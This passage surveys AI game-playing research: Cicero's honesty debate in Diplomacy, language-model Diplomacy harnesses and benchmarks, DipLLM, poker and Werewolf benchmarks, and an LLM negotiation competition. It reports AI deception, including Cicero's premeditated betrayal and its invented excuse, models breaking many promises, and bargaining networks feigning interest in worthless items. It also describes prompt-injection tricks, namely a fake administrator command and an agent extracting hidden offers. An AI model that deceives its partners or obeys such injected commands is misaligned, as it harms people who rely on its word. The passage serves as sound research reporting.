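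In the team's Reddit session, MetaAI_Official gave much the same explanation, saying that Cicero may change its mind but does not lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that it only "lied" by accident. This could account for some of the cases that Park and colleagues collected. As France, for example, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany that the two attack England.

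Another case is harder to explain this way. Cicero, again playing France, first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England defend it. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because the plan to betray England came before the promise.

A later essay, *We Need to Talk About Cicero*, points out that the plan could in theory have changed before every message, so that each was true when Cicero wrote it. The essay rejects this as an absurd way to think about honesty, since an intention that changes every few seconds is no basis for a promise. Another possible explanation is that the messages contradicted the plan. The language model sometimes wrote such messages, and the filter meant to catch them missed about a third in testing. We would need to see the plan behind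 each message, not just the messages, to tell which explanation is right.

Some of Cicero's false statements had nothing to do with its plans. After it was offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Its intents contained only moves, so the methods meant to keep it honest did not cover such claims. The language model had learned from people how a player might explain an absence.

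*We Need to Talk About Cicero* also objects that Park and colleagues' second condition is too strict, because people may reasonably back out of an agreement if they give warning. Cicero gave no warning in the cases Park and colleagues describe. But those cases are a selection, and Wongkamjan's counts do not suggest that Cicero broke its word more often than people did. "Expert liar" is therefore too strong. "Largely honest" is fair if it means that Cicero's messages usually matched its plan at the time, but misleading if taken to mean that its allies could rely on its promises.

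Mowshowitz thought this kind of honesty was a weakness, because an opponent who knew that Cicero did not mislead on purpose could ask about its plans every turn and exploit the answers.

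## General language models at the Diplomacy board

Cicero combined a planner with a language model trained on human Diplomacy games. By 2025, general chat models could negotiate and write orders without training on Diplomacy. A single model did the work that Cicero's designers had divided among many networks, and researchers could test a new model as soon as it came out. But these models have no value function for Diplomacy and don't search for an equilibrium. They rely only on their general training and the reasoning they write out before answering.

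To play Diplomacy, a language model needs a *harness*, the software that describes the game to it in text and turns its replies into moves. A better harness can make the same model play much better, so every score reflects both the model and the harness.

### What models got wrong in early 2025

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first asked models questions about Diplomacy positions. Nearly all could report where units stood and which provinces were adjacent. They did far worse when asked which provinces a power could attack and how much support it would need, because answering requires combining several of those facts.

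The same weakness appeared in play. In games with four agents and no negotiation, 70 per cent of the move orders from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded, but only 45 per cent of its orders to support its own units did. None of its orders to support another power's units succeeded, a serious gap in a game built on alliances.

Some models did worse when they could negotiate. o1 finished with 10 supply centres instead of 17, and o1-preview with 11 instead of 15. GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16. Yao and colleagues suggest that negotiating disrupted o1's planning, but their figures fit this poorly, since the success rate of its moves rose from 70 to 85 per cent and that of its attacks from 44 to 83 per cent. o1 may have been too accommodating, as its messages favoured peace over conflict by about nine to one, while DeepSeek-R1's were evenly split. The drop could also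 be due to chance, because Yao and colleagues report one final count per model and no margin of error.

The models were weak partners in Hanabi too. In two-player games, o1 averaged 16.4 points out of 25, compared with 24.65 for Ataraxos. No model reached even the lowest quarter of scores from 54,977 human games.

### Turning the board into text

Duffy, Paech and colleagues presented a harness that lets any chat model play full-press Diplomacy in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (August 2025). They wanted a 24-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a home computer, to finish whole games reliably. Their main step was to have ordinary software handle the geography that the models in *SPIN-Bench* had struggled with. For every unit, the harness lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres the player does not control, with a route to each that suits the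 unit's type, army or fleet. The entry for an Italian army in Venice, for example, lists Trieste as a neighbouring province that belongs to Austria and contains an Austrian fleet.

A turn then runs as follows:

1. All seven models write messages at the same time, either to one power or to everyone. The benchmark allowed three rounds of this.
2. Each model summarises the negotiations for its private diary, states which moves it agreed to and whether it intends to make them, and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. The prompt warns that it will not see the full conversation again when it writes its orders.
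3. The harness sends the model the board, its diary and a list of legal orders. The model reasons in writing and then gives its orders in a fixed format.
4. If the reply is late, garbled or illegal, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds its position.

The list of legal orders in the benchmark's instructions leaves out support for other powers' units. The model has to work out those orders from the map, so the orders that make an alliance useful are the hardest to write.

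The diary entry resembles Cicero's intent, but here the model talks first and settles its orders afterwards, and no filter compares the two.

### Twenty games as France

In the benchmark, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Games ended by the in-game year 1925, and the prompts were deliberately plain.

The score adds the year a model reached, the number of centres it held and, if it won, the number of years left to play. The published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900. On that count, surviving to 1925 with France's three starting centres scores 28 points, and a win scores at least 43. The table also gives each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

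| Model | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
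| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The benchmark separates strong models from weak ones but does not clearly rank the top six, which are within about three points of one another and have overlapping margins of error. Even o3's average score against six small models is below the minimum for a win, so it did not win every game. Scores have a correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena ratings, a measure of general quality, so those ratings account for roughly 40 per cent of the variation between models. Llama 3.3 has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve but still finished close to the leaders.

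The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders as invalid, depending on the model. Most models made more errors as they gained units, though o3's errors barely increased. Testing a model cost from $15 (75 cents a game) for Mistral Small to $250 ($12.50 a game) for o3.

Duffy and colleagues noticed that the other powers liked o3 much better than Kimi-K2, although both grew large. To test whether friendships made o3 reluctant to take territory, they repeated the benchmark without messages. The gap between the two models widened from 0.65 points, well within chance, to 3.1 (p = 0.021). This fits the idea that o3 held back for its allies, much as o1 may have done in *SPIN-Bench*, but the researchers did not test whether the widening was statistically significant.

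A model that earns a high score by exploiting six weak opponents may still play badly against strong ones. Two games that Duffy and colleagues describe illustrate the difference. Playing France, Kimi-K2 demanded that Italy, played by Devstral-Small, pull back its armies, and invaded after Italy complied. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself, and Russia went on to eliminate it. France is also a favourable power to play, as it was for the people in Wongkamjan's games with Cicero.

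The most important gap is that no people played. The benchmark was unchanged when Duffy and colleagues published the work at a conference in March 2026, and their ethics statement describes all the games as contests between AIs. The scores can't be used to rank o3 against Cicero, because Cicero's league result came from games with people under a different scoring rule.

### Rewriting the prompt

Under the original instructions, the models played passively. Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 per cent of the time, and a Diplomacy player who never moves can't win. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times. They first told the model to support its own attacks before anyone else's, which cut holds to 45.8 per cent. In the second version, they argued that even a failed attack forces the enemy to defend, and holds fell to 40.8 per cent. In the third, they said that holding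 never wins, required a list of centres to capture and called the units "conquistadors, not castle guards", and holds fell to 24.1 per cent.

With the third version, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10 with the plain prompt, and captured nearly twice as many centres. Ten games is a small sample, but a difference this large would happen by chance only about one time in 50. The model was the same in both sets of games, so its earlier weakness lay largely in how it understood the task.

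The researchers found such improvements by freezing a game at one turn and replaying that turn between 30 and 120 times with different prompts. This used about an eightieth of the text that full games would have needed. Repeating the list of possible moves in short form and adding a dozen worked examples each raised the share of successful orders. Removing the record of earlier orders also helped, apparently because the models tended to copy them.

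Prompts can also change which model looks best. Duffy's article for Every the same month, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, added GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to the comparison. Claude did best with basic prompts, GPT-5 improved sharply with aggressive ones, and o3 led overall.

### Persuasion and promises

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion in a separate experiment. They set up a game position dated 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve its relations in a single negotiation phase. Three models played Turkey, each using six methods for 20 trials apiece, and Mistral Small played the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power raised its rating of Turkey by any amount.

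Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved almost nothing. Lies worked 11 per cent of the time, and apologies also did better than reasoned argument. The most effective method was a jailbreak, a fake administrator's command that the recipient supposedly had to obey. It worked 31 per cent of the time and changed the ratings much more. Nobody had warned Mistral Small about such tricks, and a human player would presumably not have fallen for this one. The experiment also stopped before anyone moved, so it measured what the models said about Turkey, not whether they stopped attacking it.

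The researchers then checked whether four models kept their promises, using GPT-4o to find the promises and compare them with the next orders. The models broke between 35 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 per cent (Kimi-K2) of their promises. They kept promises to stay neutral most often, but broke between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack or support a unit. Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as an emerging sense of strategy, with models keeping the promises that required the least sacrifice. But some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, because the count includes any failure to deliver promised support, and support orders are the ones that models most often get wrong.

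### DipLLM: training a small model to choose orders

Two months before the harness appeared, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences took the opposite approach by training a language model specifically to play Diplomacy without messages between players. Their program, DipLLM, starts from Llama 3 8B, which has a third as many parameters as Devstral-Small.

A player with many units can have up to 10⁶⁴ combinations of orders, so DipLLM, like DipNet before it, chooses orders for one unit at a time. The prompt describes the board and lists the orders DipLLM has already chosen and the legal orders for the next unit. In one example, Turkey has given orders to three units, two of which support a fleet's move from the Ionian Sea to Greece. The model then has to complete a sentence giving that fleet's order.

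Deciding in sequence doesn't necessarily make the choice worse. Suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, and three combinations of orders are worth considering. Each combination has a weight, which is higher the more valuable the combination is and the more likely people are to play it.

| Paris | Marseilles | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| moves to Burgundy | supports the move | 6 |
| moves to Burgundy | moves to Spain | 2 |
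| holds | moves to Spain | 2 |

A program choosing among whole combinations would pick the supported attack with probability 6/10. A program that chooses the Paris unit's move first adds up the weights of the combinations that include each move, and so moves to Burgundy with probability 8/10. It then chooses support with probability 6/8, so it picks the supported attack with probability 8/10 × 6/8, which is also 6/10. *DipLLM* proves that the two methods give the same probabilities for any number of units.

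The weights came from older programs. DipNet played the training games, and piKL, a planning method that stays close to human play, estimated how good the orders were. Adding up every possible continuation would have taken too long, so the researchers approximated the total with the value of the combination they had sampled. The language model then learned to favour orders with high values.

Training the model and having it decide orders unit by unit worked much better together than either did alone. Against six copies of DipNet, the untrained model scored 0.2 per cent when it wrote all its orders at once. Training alone raised the score to 0.8 per cent, deciding unit by unit alone raised it to 9.9 per cent, and combining them raised it to 29.4 per cent.

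In the main comparison, one copy of a program played against six copies of another, and no program searched during play. Cicero's only role was to choose moves.

| Program | Average score | Outright wins |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero, without search | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DORA's method, started from human play | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

DipLLM's lead over Cicero is small but several times its standard error. When the researchers switched Cicero's search back on, DipLLM still scored above an equal one-seventh share against six copies of it, while using no search and taking only 10 to 20 per cent as long per turn. Adding a small amount of search raised DipLLM's score from 16.7 to 20.2 per cent. The paper names the opponent in this last test as DipNet in one place and Cicero in another, but Cicero fits the scores better, since DipLLM had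 scored 29.4 per cent against DipNet.

These results do not show that DipLLM is the better Diplomacy player. Cicero's designers trained it for opponents who talk and coordinate, which probably put it at a disadvantage here. The comparison also left out human players and Diplodocus, the strongest of the earlier no-press programs.

The claim that DipLLM needed only 1.5 per cent of Cicero's data also needs qualification. Cicero's designers never published the amount, so DipLLM's researchers estimated it from the number of graphics processors. The figure leaves out the human games used to train DipNet and the earlier self-play used to train piKL's value function. DipLLM needed little training of its own partly because it built on these extensively trained programs.

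Training still gave DipLLM a large advantage over general models of the time. In a pool with three of them, it scored 60.7 per cent, against 16.3 for o3-mini, 14.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7 for GPT-4o. Better prompts might have narrowed the gap, since they helped Devstral-Small.

### Since August 2025

As of December 2026, nobody has published a newer ranking of general models at full-press Diplomacy, or a test of them against human players. Developers have since replaced the models scored above several times, so those scores are no guide to how well current models would play.

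Later work uses Diplomacy to study how models behave. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) finds that models negotiate differently from people and that training on human messages reduces the difference, but it does not test whether this training helps models win. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that learn the game through reinforcement learning.

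In the most recent games, reported in Chan's *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a variant set in ancient China and carried lessons from one game to the next. In some conditions, the copy playing Han, the smallest state, had to consult the I Ching or Tarot cards before giving orders. Han never won, but the winners differed between conditions. Qin, for example, won five of ten games when Han used Tarot and none of ten when it used the I Ching. Each condition was a single series in which every game influenced the next, so a few early accidents could have caused such differences. Without the readings, Han held its position in 44 per cent of its orders. Chan regards this as a bias towards defence, like the one Duffy and colleagues had found in much smaller models, although the weakest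 state often has good reason to stay where it is.

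## Language models in poker, Werewolf and bargaining tournaments

Diplomacy scores show how a language model compares with the other programs, but not how far any of them is from perfect play. Heads-up poker has a better benchmark because some programs already play close to equilibrium. In March 2026, the strongest language model tested lost to one of these programs by 160 mbb (0.16 big blinds) per hand, about as much as a former computer poker champion had lost to the same program. Werewolf and bargaining have no such benchmark, so contests in those games mostly rank the entrants against each other.

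### Game Arena

In 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, a public platform where language models play against each other. It began with chess, but Google had already promised to add poker in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Kelly (2026) announced the addition of heads-up no-limit hold'em poker and the party game Werewolf in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* on 2 February 2026.

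The poker event was a three-day knockout between the top eight models on the site's poker leaderboard. The final and the release of the full leaderboard were on 4 February. Kelly's announcement, written before the final, names no winner and refers readers to Kaggle's blog for how the matches were scored. A separate test of many of the same companies' models shows that poker results depend heavily on the number of hands and the correction for luck.

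### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial poker program. The program learned through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and, like DeepStack, works out its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, held in 2018, by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands.

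Each language model played 5,000 hands, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The model received a text description of the hand so far and had to give an action and a reason. The models had no calculator and saw no worked examples. Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to correct the results for luck. The figures after ± are standard deviations of the match result, so they can be read as standard errors.

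| Player | Result (mbb per hand) | Cost of 5,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 ± 30 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 ± 37 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −182 ± 39 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 ± 101 | $142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 ± 75 | $177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 | $72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −392 ± 96 | $123 |
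| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 125 | $59 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 | $612 |
| *Folds every hand* | −646 ± 33 | |
| GPT-4o | −649 ± 150 | $34 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −1,079 ± 91 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | $403 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −1,897 ± 153 | $3 |
| *Acts at random* | −2,849 ± 300 | |

GPT-5.3 lost slightly less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. The comparison is rough because GTO Wizard AI may have improved since 2022, but it suggests that the best general models can now play about as well as Slumbot, a specialised program that won a computer championship. It doesn't show that they match professionals. No people took part in this benchmark, and although the professionals who played Libratus lost by a similar margin, 147 mbb, they faced a different opponent.

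Among the weakest models, Grok 4 and GPT-4o did no better than a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small recent model, lost more than the much older GPT-4. More reasoning had little measurable effect among the top models. GPT-5.3 cost 3.6 times as much on the higher reasoning setting and gained 22 mbb, well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 took 636 hours to play its 5,000 hands, or almost eight minutes per hand. The run cost $1,915, about 13 times the estimated cost of computing Pluribus's whole blueprint.

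The margins of error also make it hard to rank models with similar results. GPT-5.3 finished 44 mbb ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but the standard error of that difference is about 91. For a 44 mbb lead to equal two standard errors, each model would have to play about 85,000 hands, or 850,000 without AIVAT. The winner of a knockout tournament may simply have been lucky unless the matches are extremely long.

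The table shows results as of March 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, and Provost and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for new results.

### Mistakes that the win rate misses

Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. In about 2 per cent of hands, GPT-5.3 mistook two cards of the same suit for cards of different suits, or the reverse. It usually made the error before the first public cards were dealt and carried it through the rest of the hand. Every model tested sometimes made this mistake, and GPT-4 occasionally got its hand completely wrong.

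Other weaknesses barely affect the score. Provost and colleagues separate actions that lose money even against a perfect opponent from good actions played too often or too rarely. In the bluffing game with a bet of 1, a bettor who checks a winning card earns 1 instead of 1.5 against an equilibrium caller. But a bettor who never bluffs still earns 0.75 per deal against that caller, the same as with correct bluffing, though a caller who noticed could cut this to 0.50. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so a model that never bluffed in such a situation would lose nothing against it.

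The models probably make many errors of this kind. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold to the second raise and lose little. According to Provost and colleagues, the models look for the most profitable action with the hand they hold and do not seem to consider the other hands they might hold in the same position. Pluribus, by contrast, worked out its action for every possible hand before playing the one it held.

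A loss of 160 mbb is therefore only a lower bound on GPT-5.3's exploitability, and a rough one given the margin of error. The true figure could be many times higher. The 2016 version of Slumbot lost 4,020 mbb to local best response, and nobody has published a similar test of a language model.

### What Werewolf adds

In the usual form of Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the villagers know only their own role. Each night the werewolves remove a player, and each day the remaining players talk and then vote to remove someone. The villagers win if they vote out all the werewolves.

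In a game of Werewolf with eight players, two of them werewolves, a villager who votes at random among the other seven picks a werewolf 29 per cent of the time. To do better, the villagers have to notice who is lying and then convince one another.

In Werewolf, villagers gain from sharing what they have noticed, and a werewolf has to sound like a villager. The models play both roles, so the game tests how well they deceive and how well they detect deception. Heads-up poker doesn't test either skill in conversation, because the players have directly opposed interests and so nothing useful to tell each other, and they bluff by betting chips. Kelly presents Werewolf as a way to study manipulation without the risks of real use.

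On the Werewolf leaderboard of 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. Kelly reports that they caught players whose votes contradicted their public claims, and used this to win over their teammates. Google helps run the platform, and its models also led the chess leaderboard there. Outside replication would therefore be useful, though this is not evidence of unfairness. The ranking also depends on who else is playing, since a villager can reason perfectly and still lose because the other villagers don't listen. Cicero was less persuasive with people than people were with each other, and the same may be true of a model that persuades other models.

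### "Deal or No Deal"

Bargaining is a simpler setting than Werewolf or full-press Diplomacy, with two players and one agreement to reach. Researchers were training neural networks to bargain in English five years before Cicero. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divided a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, and the full set was worth 10 points to each. If they failed to agree, or recorded different agreements, both got nothing.

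The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between online workers and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but compromised too easily. One reason is that there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to counter it, so each particular counter-offer is less probable than a simple acceptance, even when countering would earn more.

To correct this, Lewis and colleagues made the network plan ahead. Before each message, it wrote ten candidates, simulated the rest of the dialogue five times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score. Suppose accepting an offer is worth 5 points, and the five simulations after a counter-offer end with 8, 8, 8, 6 and no deal, which scores 0. The counter-offer averages 6, so the network sends it instead of accepting. Cicero, which Lewis also helped design, later planned its moves first and then wrote messages to fit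 them.

They also trained the network through self-play, with its points as the reward. When both partners learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language, because the reward depended only on the final division and not on whether a person would use or understand the wording. The researchers therefore let only one partner learn, kept the other fixed as the original imitator, and trained on the human conversations again after every four updates. The anchor policy in piKL later kept Diplomacy moves close to human play in a similar way.

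The four versions then bargained with people who believed they were dealing with another person:

| Version | Deals reached | Points per deal | Points overall | Human partner's points overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| With self-play | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| With planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| With both | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The version with both improvements got the best terms, but so many people refused to deal with it that it scored no more overall than the imitator. It did much better in tests against the imitator, reaching a deal 94 per cent of the time and averaging 8.3 points. It had learned to bargain hard with a partner that gives in, but people often refuse to give in. Some of the networks also learned, without being programmed to, to feign interest in a worthless item so they could "concede" it later.

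### The MIT competition

General language models can bargain without special training, so researchers can now compare strategies written in plain English. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. It also noted that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers.

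All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. The organisers told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely on the entrant's advice. Differences in the results therefore come from the prompts and from chance.

In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. The 197 agents in the final round negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Every pair met twice in each scenario, swapping roles. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

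The seller of the chair can return it to a store for $40, and the buyer can get a similar one there for $120, so they are bargaining over the $80 difference. *Value claimed* is an agent's gain compared with going to the store. At a price of $90, the seller claims $50 and the buyer $30. If they fail to agree, both get $0.

The contracts cover several issues that matter more to one side than the other. Suppose the moving date is worth up to 800 points to a tenant and the rent up to 200, while the landlord's values are the reverse. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 500. If the tenant gets the date and the landlord gets the rent, each gets 800. *Value created* is the sum of both sides' points, so this trade raises it from 1,000 to 1,600. In the competition's contracts, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and each side got 500 if there was no deal.

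The organisers also counted messages, treating fewer as better, and had each agent's counterpart rate the experience on a questionnaire designed for people. To check this method, they asked a model to fill in the questionnaire from the viewpoint of people in 228 earlier cases. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with those people's own answers, so model ratings are a usable but imprecise substitute for human ones.

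### Why ruthless agents reached fewer deals

Agents reached a deal in 63 to 75 per cent of negotiations on average, depending on the scenario. The rate varied much more between agents, ranging from 9 to 96 per cent in the table sale.

One entrant's agent, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to lie, manipulate and never show weakness. In one game it tried to sell the chair for $150. The buyer offered $125, which was $5 more than the store charged, but the agent called this too low and demanded $140. The buyer went to the store instead, so the agent got 0 when it could have had 85.

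To find out whether this was typical, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and for *dominance* (firmness in pushing one's own interests). An agent can score high on both. The table, calculated from their regressions, shows the change in an agent's own result associated with a 50-point increase in warmth.

| Scenario | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
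|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents got slightly worse terms in most scenarios but closed more deals, and the extra deals were worth more than the concessions. They also asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, which may have kept their counterparts talking.

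Dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four scenarios. Among completed deals, more dominant agents got better results in the chair sale and the employment contract. Ruthless agents therefore seem to have lost deals because they were cold, and pushing hard did little damage by itself. Therapist 2.0, rated 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, had instructions to combine sympathy with an extreme opening offer. It sold the chair and a small cushion for $126 to a buyer that could have bought the chair at the store for $120.

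That sale also shows how weak the underlying model was. Value claimed depends only on the price, so a competent buyer would have gone to the store. Better models might respond differently to charm and threats.

Value created depended almost entirely on whether the agents reached a deal. Employment contract negotiations that ended in a deal were worth about 4,290 points to the two sides combined, and this total typically varied by less than 100. Without a deal, the total was 1,000. An agent could therefore score well on value created by closing deals reliably, even if it was no better than the others at finding clever trades.

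The regressions show only an association, because entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Warmth also explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in points between individual contract negotiations. But the association holds in all four scenarios, and it remains when the researchers account for the counterpart's style. Facing a warm counterpart was associated with an even larger gain than being warm. In the rental contract, a 50-point increase in the counterpart's warmth score went with a gain of 325 negotiation points for the agent.

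The 157 entrants whose agents Vaccaro and colleagues could track between rounds drew the wrong lesson from the preliminary round, making their prompts colder and more dominant on average.

### Stolen offers and careful preparation

An agent called Inject+Voss came second in value claimed, using a trick that would rarely work on a person. It asked its counterpart to list its first, second and final offers, and promised that the list "will not be visible to me". In one game the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss accepted $120 and claimed the entire $80 at stake. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left, which counted against it in the overall ranking. Duffy and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in Diplomacy, where a fake administrator's command was the most effective way to improve relations with Mistral Small.

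The winning approach relied on preparation. NegoMate earned the most points in the contract negotiations, and came second for the impression it left and third for value created. Its prompt made the model write a private analysis before it said anything to the other side:

1. It stated its role, then listed and ranked its goals.
2. It judged which features of the item or contract mattered and how much.
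3. It set a range of acceptable prices and a point at which to walk away.
4. It considered what the counterpart probably wanted and knew.
5. It compared several strategies and summarised the chosen one, including its opening, main arguments, planned concessions, target, bottom line and creative alternatives.

Special markers separated these notes from the messages so the counterpart would not see the notes. The prompt also instructed NegoMate to let the other side name a price first.

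In one chair sale, NegoMate set a minimum price of $100 in its notes, although its real alternative was only $40. The buyer opened at $80 and went up to $100, but dropped to $90 after NegoMate asked for $120. NegoMate then contradicted itself, accepting the earlier offer of $100 and immediately asking for $110. It still sold the chair for $100, gaining $60 of the $80 available. The minimum was arbitrary, but writing it down probably helped the model hold out for a higher price.

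Negotiation textbooks have long recommended this kind of preparation. It may have made an unusually large difference here because GPT-4o-mini does not reason at length before answering unless prompted to. Many newer models reason at length by default, so NegoMate's advantage might be smaller if every agent ran on one of them.

The competition's main results also don't show how the agents would do against people, or against agents built on better models. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperformed trained MBAs on PieArena, a 2026 benchmark that uses cases from business school courses. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail purchases in which buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2 per cent more. One agent, sent to buy an iPhone for $500, agreed to pay $900, a more expensive failure that had nothing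 to do with the other side's skill.

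## How much of each system was new

NegoMate's strong performance in MIT's negotiation competition was a new result, but it came from following advice that textbooks had long given. Game-playing programs also differ in how much of them is new. Some depend on a new algorithm. Others combine known algorithms in a new way to do something none of them could do alone. Others are new in scale or implementation, because researchers ran a familiar method with more computation, more data or much better code. And sometimes a team gets a new result, such as beating the best humans at a game, using only known methods.

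Most systems are new in more than one of these ways. The last column of the table gives the most important.

| System | What it borrowed | What it added | Main novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | CFR, grouping of similar hands and bets | nested solving during play, overnight repairs | algorithm |
| DeepNash | regularized self-play, from earlier theoretical work | a neural-network version able to handle all of Stratego | scale |
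| Ataraxos | magnetic mirror descent, update-equivalent search | a belief network, training on the most surprising moves, a fast simulator | combination and implementation |
| Diplodocus | piKL, DORA's training method | a range of λ values for modelling players, and a separate value for its own moves | algorithm |
| Cicero | piKL, a language model trained on internet text | intents, a way of labelling messages with them, filters | combination |
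| Diplomacy harness | general chat models, a game engine | a description of the map in text, lists of legal orders, private diaries | implementation |

These labels depend on how much earlier work counts as part of the system. Ataraxos is a combination if its algorithms count as borrowed, but some of its own designers invented them in 2022 and 2023. Meta's researchers likewise developed piKL a year before Cicero. The Cicero paper alone contains less new work than the series of Diplomacy papers leading up to it.

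### One penalty, different reference policies

piKL relies on human games and Ataraxos used none, but both use a KL penalty to hold their policy near a reference. piKL's reference is a prediction of what people would do, while Ataraxos's is close to choosing uniformly among all legal moves.

In the earlier piKL example, people chose the worse of two actions 80 per cent of the time, and piKL chose it 60 per cent of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1. With a uniform reference instead of the human one, piKL would choose it 27 per cent of the time. At a weight of 0.01, piKL would choose the better action more than 99.9 per cent of the time with either reference.

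The choice of reference matters most when the actions are equally good, because the best policy is then the reference itself, whatever the weight. The human reference gives 80 and 20 per cent, and the uniform one gives 50 and 50. In Diplomacy, the human reference steers the program towards the convention its partners expect, such as which of two allies should lead an attack. In Stratego, the uniform reference keeps the program hard to predict. Ataraxos could weaken its reference almost to nothing by the end of training, while Diplodocus kept the human one throughout.

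A program can also use an earlier version of its own policy as the reference, as DeepNash did. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes a simpler method that uses a running average of the network's parameters. In all but one of the test games, this method produced a significantly less exploitable policy than a uniform reference did.

### The argument over Cicero

Soon after Meta announced Cicero, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan argued that people could learn little from it about progress in AI. He considered it a complicated, specialised system with, as far as he could tell, no new techniques. Another reader replied that Cicero should at least surprise people who believed specialised programs could not be combined into something more general. Chan answered that much academic work in robotics already combines several techniques in one specialised system.

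He was largely right about the planning algorithms, which came from Meta's earlier work. But labelling millions of messages with intents was a new method, and it let a planner steer a language model even though no player had recorded a plan.

In Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis described Cicero as carefully engineered by hand, with many specialised modules and training sets, some of which experts had built for a single purpose. They also saw elements of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. For example, Cicero connects sentences to formal descriptions of moves. They thought Cicero gave little support to simply building bigger models, and that machine learning might prove more valuable inside highly structured systems.

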